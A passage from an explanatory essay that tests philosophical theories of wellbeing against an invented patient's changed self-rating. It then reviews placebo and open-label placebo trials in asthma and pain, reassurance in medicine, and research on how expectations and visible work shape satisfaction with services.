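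If happiness is on the list, Ruth gains some of it in every version, but she may lose other things. In the falsehood variant she is deceived about the work she cares about most, and in the abandoned goal she gives up an accomplishment. (An Aristotelian, who thinks that wellbeing consists of virtuous activity, would instead ask whether Ruth now lives or acts any better.)

In the oppression case, Ruth's confinement is just as bad after she comes to see her life more favourably. A list theorist can say that she is slightly better off than when she was miserable, but still badly off. On this view, her rating of 8 is far too high as a description of her life, even though the rise from 5 reflects a real gain. Arguments about contented victims of oppression often confuse whether a person's life has improved with whether it is good.

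The table gives each theory's answer to the question of whether Ruth is better off than when she said 5.

| Theory | Plain case | Falsehood | Oppression | Abandoned goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes, if she feels better | Yes, unless she finds out | Yes, if she feels better | Yes for now, perhaps not over her lifetime |
| Life satisfaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic happiness | Yes | Only if she would still say 8 knowing the truth | Her 8 doesn't count | Depends on what autonomy requires |
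| Desire theories | Yes, on most versions | No, if she must really get what she wants | Yes by her present desires, probably no by informed ones | Yes by her present desires, probably no by informed ones |
| Objective list | Yes, if happiness is on the list | Happier, but deceived | Slightly, but still badly off | Happier, but with less accomplishment |

### What if the standard is arbitrary?

An argument by the philosopher Daniel Haybron makes the move from 5 to 8 look less impressive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, people care about many things that have no common unit. Ruth has good friends and interesting work but can't walk, and her values may not determine whether her life is a 4 or a 7. Being satisfied also means judging that one's life is good enough, and her values may not determine what score is good enough either, since someone could reasonably be satisfied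 with a 2 or need a 9.

People can therefore choose a standard for other reasons, such as a belief that gratitude is a virtue or a wish for comfort. The same person might be highly satisfied with life after a funeral and dissatisfied after a school reunion, without being mistaken either time. This would be true even if survey answers were stable. Ruth could keep to one standard for forty years, and it would still be only one of several she could reasonably have chosen.

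Haybron's closest example to Ruth is a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life than before the diagnosis because he now puts more weight on fortitude and gratitude. He may still believe he was better off before, in which case his satisfaction has risen even though he thinks his wellbeing has fallen.

If Ruth came to care more about friendship and less about walking, her life now contains more of what she cares about, and she has some reason to call that a gain. If she cares about the same things as before and has only decided that less is enough, she is doing no better by her own values, and the 8 reflects a lower standard. Lowering her standard may still be worthwhile, because it may let her stop grieving. But that benefit is in how she feels, and the three-point rise in her satisfaction score doesn't measure it.

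Plant thinks a life satisfaction theorist needn't worry about any of this. If people are the authorities on their own lives, they can add up the good and bad however they like. On this theory, a person who is satisfied with a life he judges to be going badly is contradicting himself. Plant adds that 96–99% of survey respondents answer life satisfaction questions, and that differences in scores predict behaviour. For instance, people who report more dissatisfaction with their jobs are more likely to leave them.

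Those findings suggest that the numbers are meaningful, but they don't show that an 8 on Ruth's new standard is better than a 5 on her old one. The appeal to her authority will persuade only people who already accept the theory.

### Plant's objections

Plant rejects life satisfaction theory anyway, for other reasons. He first argues that it is a kind of desire theory. To judge how her life is going, Ruth must compare it with how she wants it to go. A global desire theorist would assess her wellbeing in the same way and for the same reason, which is that she is the authority on it.

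Haybron distinguished desire theories from life satisfaction theories by saying that fulfilling a desire involves actually getting what you want, while life satisfaction involves thinking that you are getting it. Plant replies that both theories come in both forms. Chris Heathwood has defended a desire theory on which believing that you are getting what you want is enough, and Sumner's satisfaction theory requires satisfaction to be informed. If Plant is right, the dispute over Ruth's imaginary readers is about whether wellbeing depends on anything outside a person's mind, rather than about satisfaction versus desire. Satisfaction theorists disagree among themselves about that, and so do desire theorists.

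His main objection is that the theory makes wellbeing whimsical. Suppose you decided yesterday that all that matters in life is having studied some philosophy, which you have, and decide today that all that matters is being King of England, which you aren't. On the theory, your life went from the best possible to the worst possible overnight. Ruth could have made her life a 10 just by deciding to, without spending a winter rethinking it. Plant notes that hedonism avoids this problem because, although gratitude exercises and other reframing often make people happier, nobody becomes maximally happy just by deciding to be.

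A defender might reply that people aren't so fickle in practice. Plant answers that a theory of wellbeing has to give the right results in possible cases too. Sumner's conditions don't help much either. Someone could be well informed and free from manipulation and still decide that their life is going well because Paris is the capital of France.

A more promising reply is that the judgement has to be sincere. Ruth can't believe in a 10 just by wanting to. Plant challenges this reply with the case of a gay man from a deeply religious family who can't stop believing that homosexuality is wrong, although he would like to. If his sincere belief decides the matter, his life is going badly because of a belief he can't control. Plant asks in what sense the man is then the authority on his own wellbeing.

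That may be too quick, because people can be authorities on things they don't control, such as whether something hurts. But requiring sincerity still doesn't exclude someone who really thinks their life is good because of Paris. On the theory, that person's 8 is worth as much as Ruth's, although Ruth has far better reasons for hers.

Plant also objects that the theory leaves out too many creatures. Babies and most animals can't judge their lives as a whole. If wellbeing consists of that judgement, nothing can be good or bad for them, and setting fire to a dog doesn't make it worse off. It doesn't help to ask how the dog would judge its life if it could, because an animal capable of such a judgement would be a different creature.

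Sumner tried to avoid this result by counting every creature that can feel pleasure or pain, and requiring informed and autonomous judgement only from those capable of it. Plant replies that if feelings count whether or not anyone judges them important, subjectivism is false. The objection doesn't directly affect Ruth, who can judge her own life, but it does affect reassurance more generally. A nurse who soothes a frightened toddler surely does the child some good, even though the child has no opinion about its life.

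### Sour grapes

Philosophers call a preference or contentment adaptive when someone forms it by adjusting to limited options. Jon Elster made the idea of adaptive preferences famous in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In one reading, the fox acquires a false belief about the grapes. In another, his beliefs are accurate but his tastes change, so he no longer wants such grapes. Tasting one would correct the false belief, but it wouldn't restore his old tastes.

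Elster was mainly interested in the change of taste. He objected that it happens without the fox choosing or noticing it. He contrasted this with character planning, in which people deliberately try to want what they can have. Ruth's plain case could fit either description, since she may have worked at her new outlook all winter or it may have developed without her noticing. It isn't obvious that this difference alone could decide whether she is better off, since she ends up with the same life and the same opinion of it either way.

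Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, was more concerned that contentment can hide deprivation. People who have long been deprived, such as landless labourers or beggars without hope, may learn to be content with very little. A government that measures wellbeing by satisfaction or fulfilled desires will underestimate their deprivation, and may do least for the people who have most completely given up hope. Sen preferred to look at what people are able to do and be.

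Martha Nussbaum, who also developed this approach, describes in *Women and Human Development* (2000) women she met in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They hadn't thought of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme raised the subject. Afterwards they were much more discontented and asked the local government for clean water and electricity.

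This is Ruth's case in reverse. The women's opinion of their lives fell before their circumstances had changed, so the programme would have looked like a failure in a satisfaction survey. But they had learned something true, and it gave them a reason to demand better conditions. In the oppression variant, a social worker might conclude from Ruth's 8 that she didn't need any help. Sen's and Nussbaum's examples show that contentment is a poor guide to what people lack, not that it is worth nothing to the person who has it.

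### The case for adapting

The Stoics thought that people should adapt their desires. Epictetus, who was born into slavery and whom ancient writers describe as lame, advised his students to wish for things to happen as they do happen. He said that lameness impedes the leg but not the will.

A Stoic would approve of Ruth's reframing in the plain case because it corrects a false belief, not because it cheers her up. The Stoics held that virtue is the only real good, so on their view Ruth was mistaken to think that losing the use of her legs had ruined her life, and the 5 rested on that mistake. A Stoic would be less impressed by the falsehood variant, even if Ruth's readers were real, because she controls admiring readers no more than she controls her legs. Stoic advice is hardest to accept in the oppression variant, particularly when it comes from the family who are keeping her at home.

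Adapting one's preferences can be reasonable. Many children want to be astronauts, and it would do them no good to still long for it at fifty. People who want attainable things are also able to pursue them. Some philosophers therefore distinguish good adaptive preferences from bad ones by asking whether the person would endorse them on reflection. Ruth probably would in the plain case, but she might not in the case of the abandoned goal if she admitted to herself that she was afraid.

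This test works less well in cases of oppression, because Ruth's family may have influenced how she reflects as well as what she wants. Requiring her to reflect with full information about every alternative would help, but hardly anyone's preferences could meet that standard.

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. Ruth's case supports him. Her adaptation is easiest to see in the plain version, where the thing she stopped longing for really is out of reach, yet that version is the least troubling. The others seem wrong because of the lie, the indoctrination, or the loss of a job she might have loved.

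Dismissing contentment as adaptive is also risky. Someone who assumes that life with a disability must be bad will take Ruth's 5 as the truth and her 8 as a coping mechanism, although she knows far more about her life than they do.

### Where the theories agree

The theories come closest to agreeing when Ruth both feels better and judges her life to be better. Hedonists, life satisfaction theorists and Sumner would all call this a gain, as would most desire and list theorists, but they would not agree on how much she had gained. A hedonist would look at how much less sad she is, while a list theorist would count her happiness as one good among several.

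Life satisfaction theorists count all of the other three variants as improvements, and hedonists count at least the immediate gain in feeling. But if only the rating rises, as when Ruth says 8 just to please her doctor, she is no better off on any of the theories.

People disagree about the falsehood variant because they disagree about whether wellbeing can depend on facts outside the mind. In the oppression variant, some take Ruth's present feelings and wishes at face value, while others ask where they came from or what else she lacks. The abandoned-goal variant depends more on the facts of her case. If Ruth would have enjoyed teaching, even a hedonist can say that she would have been better off staying discontented and taking the job.

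## What do medical trials show about feeling better without getting better?

Ruth is invented, so it was easy to change only her outlook. Researchers who study real patients have to measure each patient's physical condition, ask how the patient feels, and see whether the two change together.

Asthma suits this kind of study well. The airways tighten and swell, making it hard to breathe out, and doctors can measure the obstruction by FEV1, the volume of air a person can force out in one second. The inhaled drug albuterol quickly widens the airways and raises FEV1.

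Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues (2011), in *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma*, compared albuterol with two placebos and with no treatment. Their crossover trial enrolled 46 of the 79 people screened. Those enrolled had mild to moderate asthma, and albuterol had raised their FEV1 by at least 12%. Over four visits, three to seven days apart, each patient received an albuterol inhaler, a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture with a needle that doesn't pierce the skin, and no treatment, in random order. The trial had three such rounds, and 39 patients completed all 12 visits. Neither patients nor staff knew which inhaler contained the drug.

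At each visit, the researchers measured FEV1 before treatment and every 20 minutes for two hours afterwards. Patients rated how much their symptoms had improved on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely), which the researchers converted to percentages. Patients also said whether they thought the treatment was genuine.

| | Albuterol | Placebo inhaler | Sham acupuncture | No treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
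| Average rise in FEV1 | 20.1% | 7.5% | 7.3% | 7.1% |
| How often FEV1 rose by at least 12% | 77% | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Average improvement patients reported | 50% | 45% | 46% | 21% |
| Patients who thought the treatment was genuine | 73% | 66% | 85% | |

FEV1 rose 7% with the placebos, but it also rose 7% at the no-treatment visits, when patients just sat and repeated the breathing test, so the placebos seem to have done nothing for their airways. Without those visits, the rise would have looked like a placebo effect on the lungs. Yet patients reported about twice as much improvement with a placebo as with no treatment.

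Patients also barely noticed the drug's effect on their lungs. Albuterol raised FEV1 nearly three times as much as the placebos did, yet patients rated it only four or five percentage points higher, a difference that chance could explain. A clinic that chose treatments by patients' ratings alone would have had no good reason to prefer albuterol to the placebos.

Wechsler and colleagues cite an earlier trial with a similar result. In that trial, 610 asthma patients took either a placebo or the drug montelukast, and some first received an optimistic description of the treatment. The description improved how patients on the placebo said they felt, but not their objective measures. Among patients on the drug, it improved neither.

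### Is relief enough?

Wechsler and colleagues wrote that placebo effects "can be clinically meaningful and can rival the effects of active medication". But they also warned that patients' reports can be unreliable, and said doctors treating asthma should rely more on objective measures.

According to MDedge's *Asthma Patients’ Perceptions Contradict Objective Treatment Responses*, the anthropologist Daniel Moerman pointed out in an editorial in the same issue of the journal that people with asthma seek care because they are wheezing and feel suffocated, not because their FEV1 is low. He thought the outcomes patients prefer should outweigh the doctor's judgement for asthma, migraine, back pain, depression and any other condition defined by its symptoms.

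The surgeon David Gorski replied in Respectful Insolence's *Dangerous placebo medicine for asthma* that a patient who feels better on a placebo still has untreated asthma. Over time, inflammation can narrow the airways further. When a patient's lungs already work badly, a smaller decline is enough to make an attack life-threatening. Gorski compares the patient's relief to what can happen after bleeding between the skull and the brain, when a patient may wake up and feel well for several hours before collapsing. He admits that the comparison is over the top, but it shows that a patient can feel well while in serious danger.

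Peter Lipson, a doctor writing for Science-Based Medicine, makes the more practical objection that real treatment already includes whatever benefit comes from attention and care. In the trial, patients on albuterol reported at least as much relief as patients on a placebo, and their lungs also worked better. So even someone who cares mostly about symptoms has no reason to choose the placebo for asthma.

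Relief could plausibly lead patients into danger. Wechsler and colleagues note that some patients don't realise how restricted their breathing is until a drug improves it, so they may not notice that they need treatment if they judge by how they feel. The trial doesn't show how often relief leads to danger, because the researchers watched people with fairly mild asthma for two hours at a time.

Wechsler and colleagues also suggest that emergency visits and quality of life may matter more to patients than FEV1, a suggestion Lipson calls "folly". Emergency visits would be a useful check on patients' ratings, but they too depend partly on how patients feel. Someone who feels fine with narrowed airways will stay at home, so a fall in visits could mean that asthma has improved or that patients have stopped noticing it.

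### Did patients feel better, or only say so?

Moerman's argument assumes that the placebos made patients feel less breathless. The patients may instead have felt no better and reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

Wechsler and colleagues think this is unlikely because patients reported some improvement even without treatment, when patients who wanted to please would, they argue, have reported none. That argument isn't strong, because patients who wanted to please would presumably report more improvement after a treatment than after none, which is what happened. They write elsewhere in the paper that patients "overwhelmingly reported no improvement" without treatment, so the average of 21% must have come from a minority of the answers.

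Blinding couldn't solve this problem, because patients always knew when they had received nothing. The scale also couldn't record worsening symptoms, and nobody asked patients how breathless they were before each treatment.

People may report less pain to be polite, so pain researchers have scanned their brains for evidence that is harder to produce that way. They distinguish pain, which is an experience, from nociception, the nervous system's processing of signals about actual or possible damage to the body. A placebo might reduce nociception, leave it unchanged but alter how the brain evaluates the signals, or alter only the pain rating a person gives.

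*Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data* (Zunhammer, Spisák and colleagues, 2021) combined scans of 603 healthy volunteers from 20 experiments. The volunteers received equally strong painful stimuli with a placebo and in a control condition. Placebos reduced pain-related brain activity in several areas, but by less than 0.2 standard deviations. Volunteers who reported more relief tended to show larger reductions, including in the thalamus, which relays signals from the body. The researchers concluded that placebos may affect nociception (the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli), the emotions and decisions surrounding pain, or both. A change on a scan doesn't by itself show that a person hurts less, because deciding how to rate pain also involves brain activity.

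A more specific measure is the Neurologic Pain Signature, a pattern of brain activity that tracks how strong a painful stimulus is. In an earlier analysis of the same 603 people, placebos reduced reported pain by 0.66 standard deviations but the signature by only 0.08.

In *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024) ran a large experiment, with 392 people in the brain analysis. They applied the same cream to different patches of skin, describing it as an effective painkiller called Prodicaine on one patch and as an inactive cream on the other. To make this convincing, they showed participants favourable ratings supposedly from earlier volunteers and secretly applied less heat to the Prodicaine patch.

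Although both patches received the same heat in the scanner, participants rated the pain about 30% lower on the Prodicaine patch. They also rated pain from pressure about 28% lower, even though the preparation had used only heat. The Neurologic Pain Signature didn't change for either kind of pain, and for heat, the data favoured the hypothesis of no effect by 23 to 1. But the placebo reduced a different brain pattern, which predicts how much pain people report beyond what the strength of the stimulus explains. The researchers concluded that placebos mainly affect how the brain evaluates pain.

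Someone who hurts less has gained something even if the nociceptive signal from their finger is unchanged, because they wanted to be rid of the pain. Asthma is different because patients need to breathe, not just feel that they are breathing easily.

The experiment doesn't entirely rule out the possibility that people reported less pain to be polite, though. Researchers had built the brain pattern that changed by training it to predict pain ratings, so it might partly reflect how people choose a rating. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues think the brain changes were not just a response to what the experimenters seemed to want, partly because people who had expected more relief didn't show larger changes. They leave open whether the changes reflect trivial biases or something with lasting effects on how people behave. Most likely, people felt some real relief, but nobody can say exactly how much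 of the fall in ratings it accounts for.

How people come to expect relief may matter too. Spisak, Hartmann and colleagues reanalysed 16 of the 20 experiments, with 409 people, in *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo* (2026). In some experiments, people were only told that the treatment would help. In others, the experimenters also let them experience relief beforehand, usually by secretly weakening the stimulus. Words alone reduced pain by 9.2 points out of 100, and words with experience by 12.2. The gap was larger in standard deviations, at 0.37 against 0.74. But after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, baseline pain and differences between studies, the gap in points shrank to 1.34, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

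Only the experiments that added experience also showed significant reductions in activity in the primary somatosensory cortex and the middle and back of the insula, areas that process bodily sensations. So past relief may affect how the brain processes pain in ways that a promise alone does not. All the volunteers were healthy and their pain was brief, which limits what the results can show about people who have been in pain for years.

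### Placebos without deception

A doctor who prescribes a placebo as if it were a drug is lying to the patient. Open-label placebos avoid this because the doctor tells the patient that the pills contain no active ingredient.

Ted Kaptchuk, senior author of the asthma trial, led the best-known early trial of this idea in 2010. For three weeks, 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome, a condition that causes abdominal pain and disturbed bowel habits, received either pills they knew were placebos or no treatment. Adequate relief was reported by 59% of the patients who took the pills and 35% of those who received no treatment.

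The patients knew the pills were placebos, but the pills came with an encouraging explanation. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) lists its four points: the placebo effect is powerful, the body responds to placebos automatically, a positive attitude isn't necessary, and it is important to keep taking the pills. Many later trials have used the same explanation.

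Fendel and colleagues combined 60 randomised trials of open-label placebos, with 4,648 participants. They found a small average benefit, which was larger in self-reports than in objective measures of people's bodies or behaviour. Most of the trials involved generally healthy people rather than patients, and half lasted a week or less.

Telling patients they are taking a placebo removes the deception but not response bias, a systematic difference between what people report and what they feel. In an ordinary drug trial, patients don't know whether they have the drug or the placebo, so a wish to please should affect both groups about equally. In an open-label placebo trial, patients know which group they are in. Those who have heard that placebos are powerful may feel they ought to report some improvement, while those who hoped for a new treatment and got nothing may be disappointed and give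 worse ratings. Either reaction would make the placebo look better, even if it relieved no one's symptoms.

Fendel and colleagues made an exception to the usual rules when they assessed the trials' risk of bias. Those rules would have rated every trial as high risk, because participants knew what they had received and this was likely to affect their answers. The researchers lowered the rating to "some concerns" when a trial had no other reason for a high one. They argued that the effect of knowing one's group can't be separated from the placebo effect itself, and that all the trials would otherwise have had the same rating. The change is a reasonable way to compare the trials with one another, but it doesn't reduce the bias.

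In some trials, the control group receives the same inert treatment, but with a technical explanation that gives no reason to expect a benefit. Both groups go through the same ritual, so a difference between them is less likely to come from disappointment at getting nothing. Fendel and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which open-label placebos helped patients more than no treatment or a waiting list, but not more than usual care. Some of the placebos' apparent advantage may therefore come from comparing them with people who got no help.

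*Open-Label Placebo Injection for Chronic Back Pain With Functional Neuroimaging* (2024) compared usual care with an injection that patients knew was inert. After treatment, the injection group reported 0.61 points less pain on an 11-point scale than the usual-care group. Pain had fallen by at least 30% for 20 of the 44 patients followed up in the injection group and 18 of the 47 in the usual-care group. The benefit was not significant across the full year of follow-up. Even if patients rated their pain sincerely, the average improvement was small.

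### How is therapy different from a placebo?

Cognitive reappraisal is a form of reframing common in psychotherapy. Suppose a friend hasn't answered a message from a woman with depression, and she decides that the friend despises her. A therapist might ask what else could explain the silence and suggest that she call. If she learns that the friend has been ill, she feels better because she has corrected a mistake.

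The therapist aims to make her beliefs more accurate as well as less distressing, which Sumner's information condition would also require. If the friend really has ended the friendship, it would be a mistake to persuade her otherwise, even if that cheered her up for a week. The therapist might instead question her further conclusion that nobody will ever like her.

Besides improving her mood score, reappraisal may help the woman start seeing friends again or return to work. These changes matter to her in themselves. They are also useful evidence because patients in a therapy trial usually know that they are receiving therapy. A patient who likes the therapist may exaggerate their improvement on a mood questionnaire, but is less likely to return to work for that reason. However, a questionnaire about daily functioning is still a self-report, and someone may return to work because they need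 the money rather than because they have recovered.

In *Reducing Emotional Distress with Open-Label Placebos*, Schienle and Kogler (2024) compared reappraisal with open-label placebos. They showed unpleasant pictures to 183 people in four groups. One group took a placebo pill with detailed instructions on how to swallow it, another took the pill without those instructions, a third only imagined taking one, and the fourth used reappraisal. The groups did not differ in how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, or in pulse or blood pressure.

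This doesn't show that therapy works no better than a sugar pill. The experiment had no untreated group, so all four methods may have helped equally, or none of them. An unpleasant picture is also a poor stand-in for a distorted belief, because people who find it unpleasant haven't made a mistake that reappraisal could correct.

### When does reassurance help?

In *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management* (2010), primary care doctors said they ordered laboratory tests to reassure 226 of 1,147 patients (20%).

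Tests can also cause worry. Across all the patients with results, who had about ten tests each, 64% had at least one abnormal result. Many of them may have been ill, but healthy people get abnormal results too. Laboratories commonly set the normal range so that 95% of healthy people fall within it. If ten such tests were independent, a healthy person would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one abnormal result. A doctor who orders ten tests to reassure a healthy patient could easily have to explain a meaningless abnormality.

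Normal results seem to reassure people, at least at first. The 2010 survey *How do people respond to self-test results?* included 411 people whose self-test result was normal. Of these, 393 said the result had reassured them, but only 321 said they had confidence in it. At least 72 people therefore felt reassured by a result they did not say they trusted. Most people took no further action, and only 6% consulted a doctor. That is sensible if the result is correct, but if it is wrong, someone who is ill may put off getting help.

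Repeating a reassuring message may add little. *An intervention to reassure patients about test results* describes a pilot trial in a chest pain clinic where all patients received a pamphlet about their tests and some also discussed it with a nurse. The discussion, which mostly repeated the pamphlet, did not significantly improve reassurance. Because every patient received the pamphlet, the trial can't show whether the pamphlet itself helped.

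An explanation that fits the patient's own symptoms may work better. In interviews for *‘The doctors were more knowledgeable about what I had’* (2025), some patients with respiratory infections said that a physical examination and an explanation reassured them before any test. One British patient started to feel much better while still in the doctor's office. Interviews can't show how common this is or how long it lasts, but they suggest the relief came partly from understanding the illness.

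Reassurance may also change what people do. Someone with ordinary low back pain who believes that bending will damage their spine may stop exercising, lose strength and become more disabled. If a physiotherapist correctly explains that movement is safe, the patient may worry less and become active again. To test whether such education helps, a trial would need to measure activity and disability as well as fear.

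Reassurance can prolong some anxiety disorders. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder might ask their partner whether the stove is off. The partner says yes and the person feels better, but ten minutes later the doubt comes back and they ask again. The usual cognitive-behavioural explanation is that the relief reinforces the asking, and the person never learns that the doubt would fade without an answer. Therapists therefore often help families stop answering such questions.

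The partner's answer may be true every time, and the relief is real. If the person rated each answer right after hearing it, every rating might be high, even as the questions took up more and more of the day. The harm would show only in a measure taken over weeks, such as how often the person asks or whether they can leave the house.

Doctors also have to reassure patients without leading them to ignore new symptoms. *Governing the attention dividend* (2026) recommends safety-netting, in which the doctor explains what a test has ruled out and what remains uncertain, tells the patient which symptoms should bring them back, and makes someone responsible for follow-up. The article distinguishes this from false reassurance because the follow-up, rather than the tone, keeps the patient safe.

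### Is the symptom the harm or a warning?

How much relief is worth depends largely on the role symptoms play in the illness. Jewish Journal's *the power of placebo* contrasts high blood pressure with migraine. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so doctors have to judge treatment by measuring the pressure. Migraine has no comparable objective test, and treatment aims to relieve the symptoms. Most illnesses fall between the two.

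When pain is the main harm, reducing it is most of what the patient wants from treatment. Researchers still have to check that patients aren't reporting relief just to be polite, but they can count the relief as an improvement without finding a change in the body. If a symptom is a warning, however, relief can do harm by removing the patient's reason to act.

Breathlessness in asthma is both a source of distress and a sign of restricted airflow. *Study Examines the Placebo Response in Patients With Asthma*, a summary from a centre at the US National Institutes of Health, reports that the placebos in the asthma trial eased patients' distress but did not improve their restricted airflow, which causes many of the life-threatening consequences of untreated asthma. It lists both better lung function and relief as goals of treatment.

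A diagnosis alone doesn't show whether a symptom is mainly a warning or mainly a harm. Chest pain is a warning until a doctor has ruled out heart disease and other dangerous causes. After that, the pain and worry may be most of the problem. Back pain is often mainly a harm, but it becomes an urgent warning if the patient also loses control of their bladder. Moerman's list of conditions in which patients' preferences should prevail is too broad because it includes asthma and many autoimmune disorders, in which damage can continue while the patient feels better.

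Patients can keep the relief in such cases if they have another way to notice danger. Someone with asthma can use a peak flow meter, a device that measures how fast they can breathe out, and take their medicine when the reading falls, even if they feel fine.

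## When does managing expectations or building trust improve a service?

People who use a bus, a clinic or a street-cleaning service can rarely check their impressions against an objective measure, so they judge the service partly by what they expected of it.

The standard account of how expectations affect satisfaction is the expectancy-disconfirmation model. In *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, Oliver (1980) proposed that satisfaction depends on what people expected and on how much better or worse the service turned out to be. Researchers call this difference disconfirmation, and it is positive when the service exceeds expectations. Oliver's two-stage field study of flu vaccination supported the model both for people who had the vaccine and for people who didn't.

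A simplified version of the model is

Satisfaction = a × expectation + b × (performance − expectation)

where a and b are positive weights. Improving performance by one point always adds b. Lowering expectations by one point also adds b, because the service now compares better, but it takes away a. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, each point off expectations adds 0.4, so lowering expectations by a point and a half raises satisfaction as much as a one-point improvement in the service. If a is larger than b, lowering expectations makes people less satisfied.

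The earlier invented waiting-time example left out the first term, so lower expectations always helped. In practice, higher expectations can make people more satisfied by changing what they notice. Someone who has heard that a clinic is excellent may remember the attentive nurse and overlook the peeling paint.

### Does lowering expectations work?

Most tests of the model in public services have used surveys. *Expectations, performance, and citizen satisfaction with urban services* (Van Ryzin, 2004) analysed a survey of New York City residents and found that both expectations and disconfirmation mattered a great deal to their satisfaction. The results suggested that managers should promote high expectations as well as good services, whereas someone considering disconfirmation alone might conclude that managers should lower expectations. *The Expectancy-Disconfirmation Model and Citizen Satisfaction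 with Public Services*, a meta-analysis by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, found that the model held up across existing studies, but the results depended partly on study design, and the studies covered a limited range of services.

Surveys can't easily separate expectations from their effects, because a resident who is pleased with the street cleaning may misremember having always expected it to be good. An experiment can avoid this by setting people's expectations before they see the service. *Revisiting the expectancy disconfirmation model* identifies only one experiment that had tested the full model, published by Van Ryzin in 2013. He varied both what people expected of a hypothetical street-cleaning service and how well it performed, and the results supported the model's central claim. But reading a few sentences about an imaginary city probably doesn't create the same kind of expectation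 as living on a dirty street for ten years.

In *Citizen expectations and government performance*, Van Ryzin says that people compare a service with their expectations implicitly. They may therefore not realise that a promise or a warning has changed their rating.

Lowering expectations can fail partly because people have more than one kind. The political scientist Oliver James distinguishes what people think a service will be like from what they think it should be like. A rail company that warns of delays all winter may convince passengers that their trains will be late without convincing them that this is acceptable. TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory* makes the related point that people who expected something bad and got it are unlikely to be satisfied. Researchers have therefore suggested other standards of comparison, such as what people want, consider ideal or fair, or have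 experienced before.

Low expectations can also change what people do. Residents who expect nothing from the council may stop reporting broken street lights, and the fall in complaints will then look like an improvement. The women Nussbaum met in Andhra Pradesh started to demand clean water only once they expected more.

### What does an announced wait give people?

An announced waiting time can help people plan, relieve their uncertainty, or just lower their expectations. Suppose a sign at a bus stop shows that the next bus will arrive in 12 minutes. A passenger can buy a coffee in the meantime and stop wondering whether the bus is coming. They may also be less annoyed by the 12-minute wait simply because they expected it.

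*Where Is My Bus?* (Watkins, Ferris and colleagues, 2011) studied riders in the Seattle area, some of whom used a phone service that gave live arrival times. Only riders without live times overestimated how long they had waited. Riders with live times also waited almost two minutes less, presumably because they could time their walk to the stop. They had chosen to use the service, so they may have been better planners to begin with. But the shorter wait is a change in their circumstances, which a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown.

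The signs in the Israeli hospital calmed people during short waits but made them more aggressive during long ones. Relief from uncertainty alone wouldn't obviously explain this reversal, which suggests that people were judging their wait against the announced time, and perhaps treating that time as a promise.

Staff can exploit this by overstating the wait, but they then give up some of the other benefits. A sign that adds ten minutes to every estimate will pleasantly surprise passengers, except those who trust it, go for a coffee and miss the bus. A hospital could more honestly protect patients who wait longer than usual by giving a range, such as "most people wait between one and two hours".

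### What if customers can see the work?

A company can also change how a wait feels by showing customers what is happening. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) tested this with simulated travel websites. Participants searched for flights and either got their results at once or waited for up to a minute. Some of those who waited saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and an animation of fares coming in. Everyone received the same flights at the same prices.

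In an experiment with 266 people, those who saw the service's work rated its value at 5.36 out of 7 on average, against 4.96 for those who saw only a progress bar. In another experiment, 118 people used an instant site and a slower one, then said which they would choose. When the slower site displayed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after a minute.

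A third experiment tested whether people liked the display because it informed them. Before the search, some participants saw a message that the site was preparing to search 100 sites, along with a list of those sites.

| What participants saw | Perceived value (out of 7) | Sites they thought the service had searched |
|---|---|---|
| Instant results | 4.76 | 19 |
| List, then instant results | 4.97 | 25 |
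| 30-second wait with progress bar | 3.82 | 21 |
| List, then 30-second wait with progress bar | 4.49 | 53 |
| 30-second wait with running display | 5.13 | 28 |

People who read the list and then waited thought the service had searched the most sites, but they valued it less than people who watched the display. People also felt about equally uncertain with or without the display. Buell and Norton concluded that watching the work made people feel the company had made an effort for them, and that they felt grateful and valued the service more in return. Their statistical analysis fits that account, but participants answered the questions about effort, gratitude and value in the same survey, so it can't establish which came first.

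In the next experiment, Buell and Norton varied how many sites the service appeared to search. The display raised perceived value overall, and they found no evidence that the effect depended on the amount of work. But the gain was clear when the service searched 36 sites (5.16 against 4.47) and too small to distinguish from chance when it searched three (4.65 against 4.44). It is therefore too early to conclude that a display works equally well when there is little work to show.

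They call this number "actual labor", but the websites were simulations, so none of the experiments displayed a real search. For a customer who wants a cheap ticket quickly, the slower site provides a worse service because it delivers the same ticket a minute later. Some people may enjoy watching the search, which would be a small but real benefit. But if a company adds a delay to play an animation, its customers wait longer and feel grateful for work the company didn't do.

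Unlike an animation, a view of the real work gives customers true information and may improve the work itself. In laboratory studies, Buell, Kim and Tsay (2015), in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, found that customers who could watch the process appreciated the employees more and valued the service more. Employees who could see their customers felt their work mattered more and were more willing to make an effort. An animation can produce the effect on customers but not the effect on employees.

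### Do satisfied patients get better care?

Patients often can't tell whether their treatment was the right one, whereas a traveller can at least compare two ticket prices. Patients' ratings may also affect a doctor's pay, so a doctor who wants good ratings might agree to a scan or a drug that a patient asks for but doesn't need.

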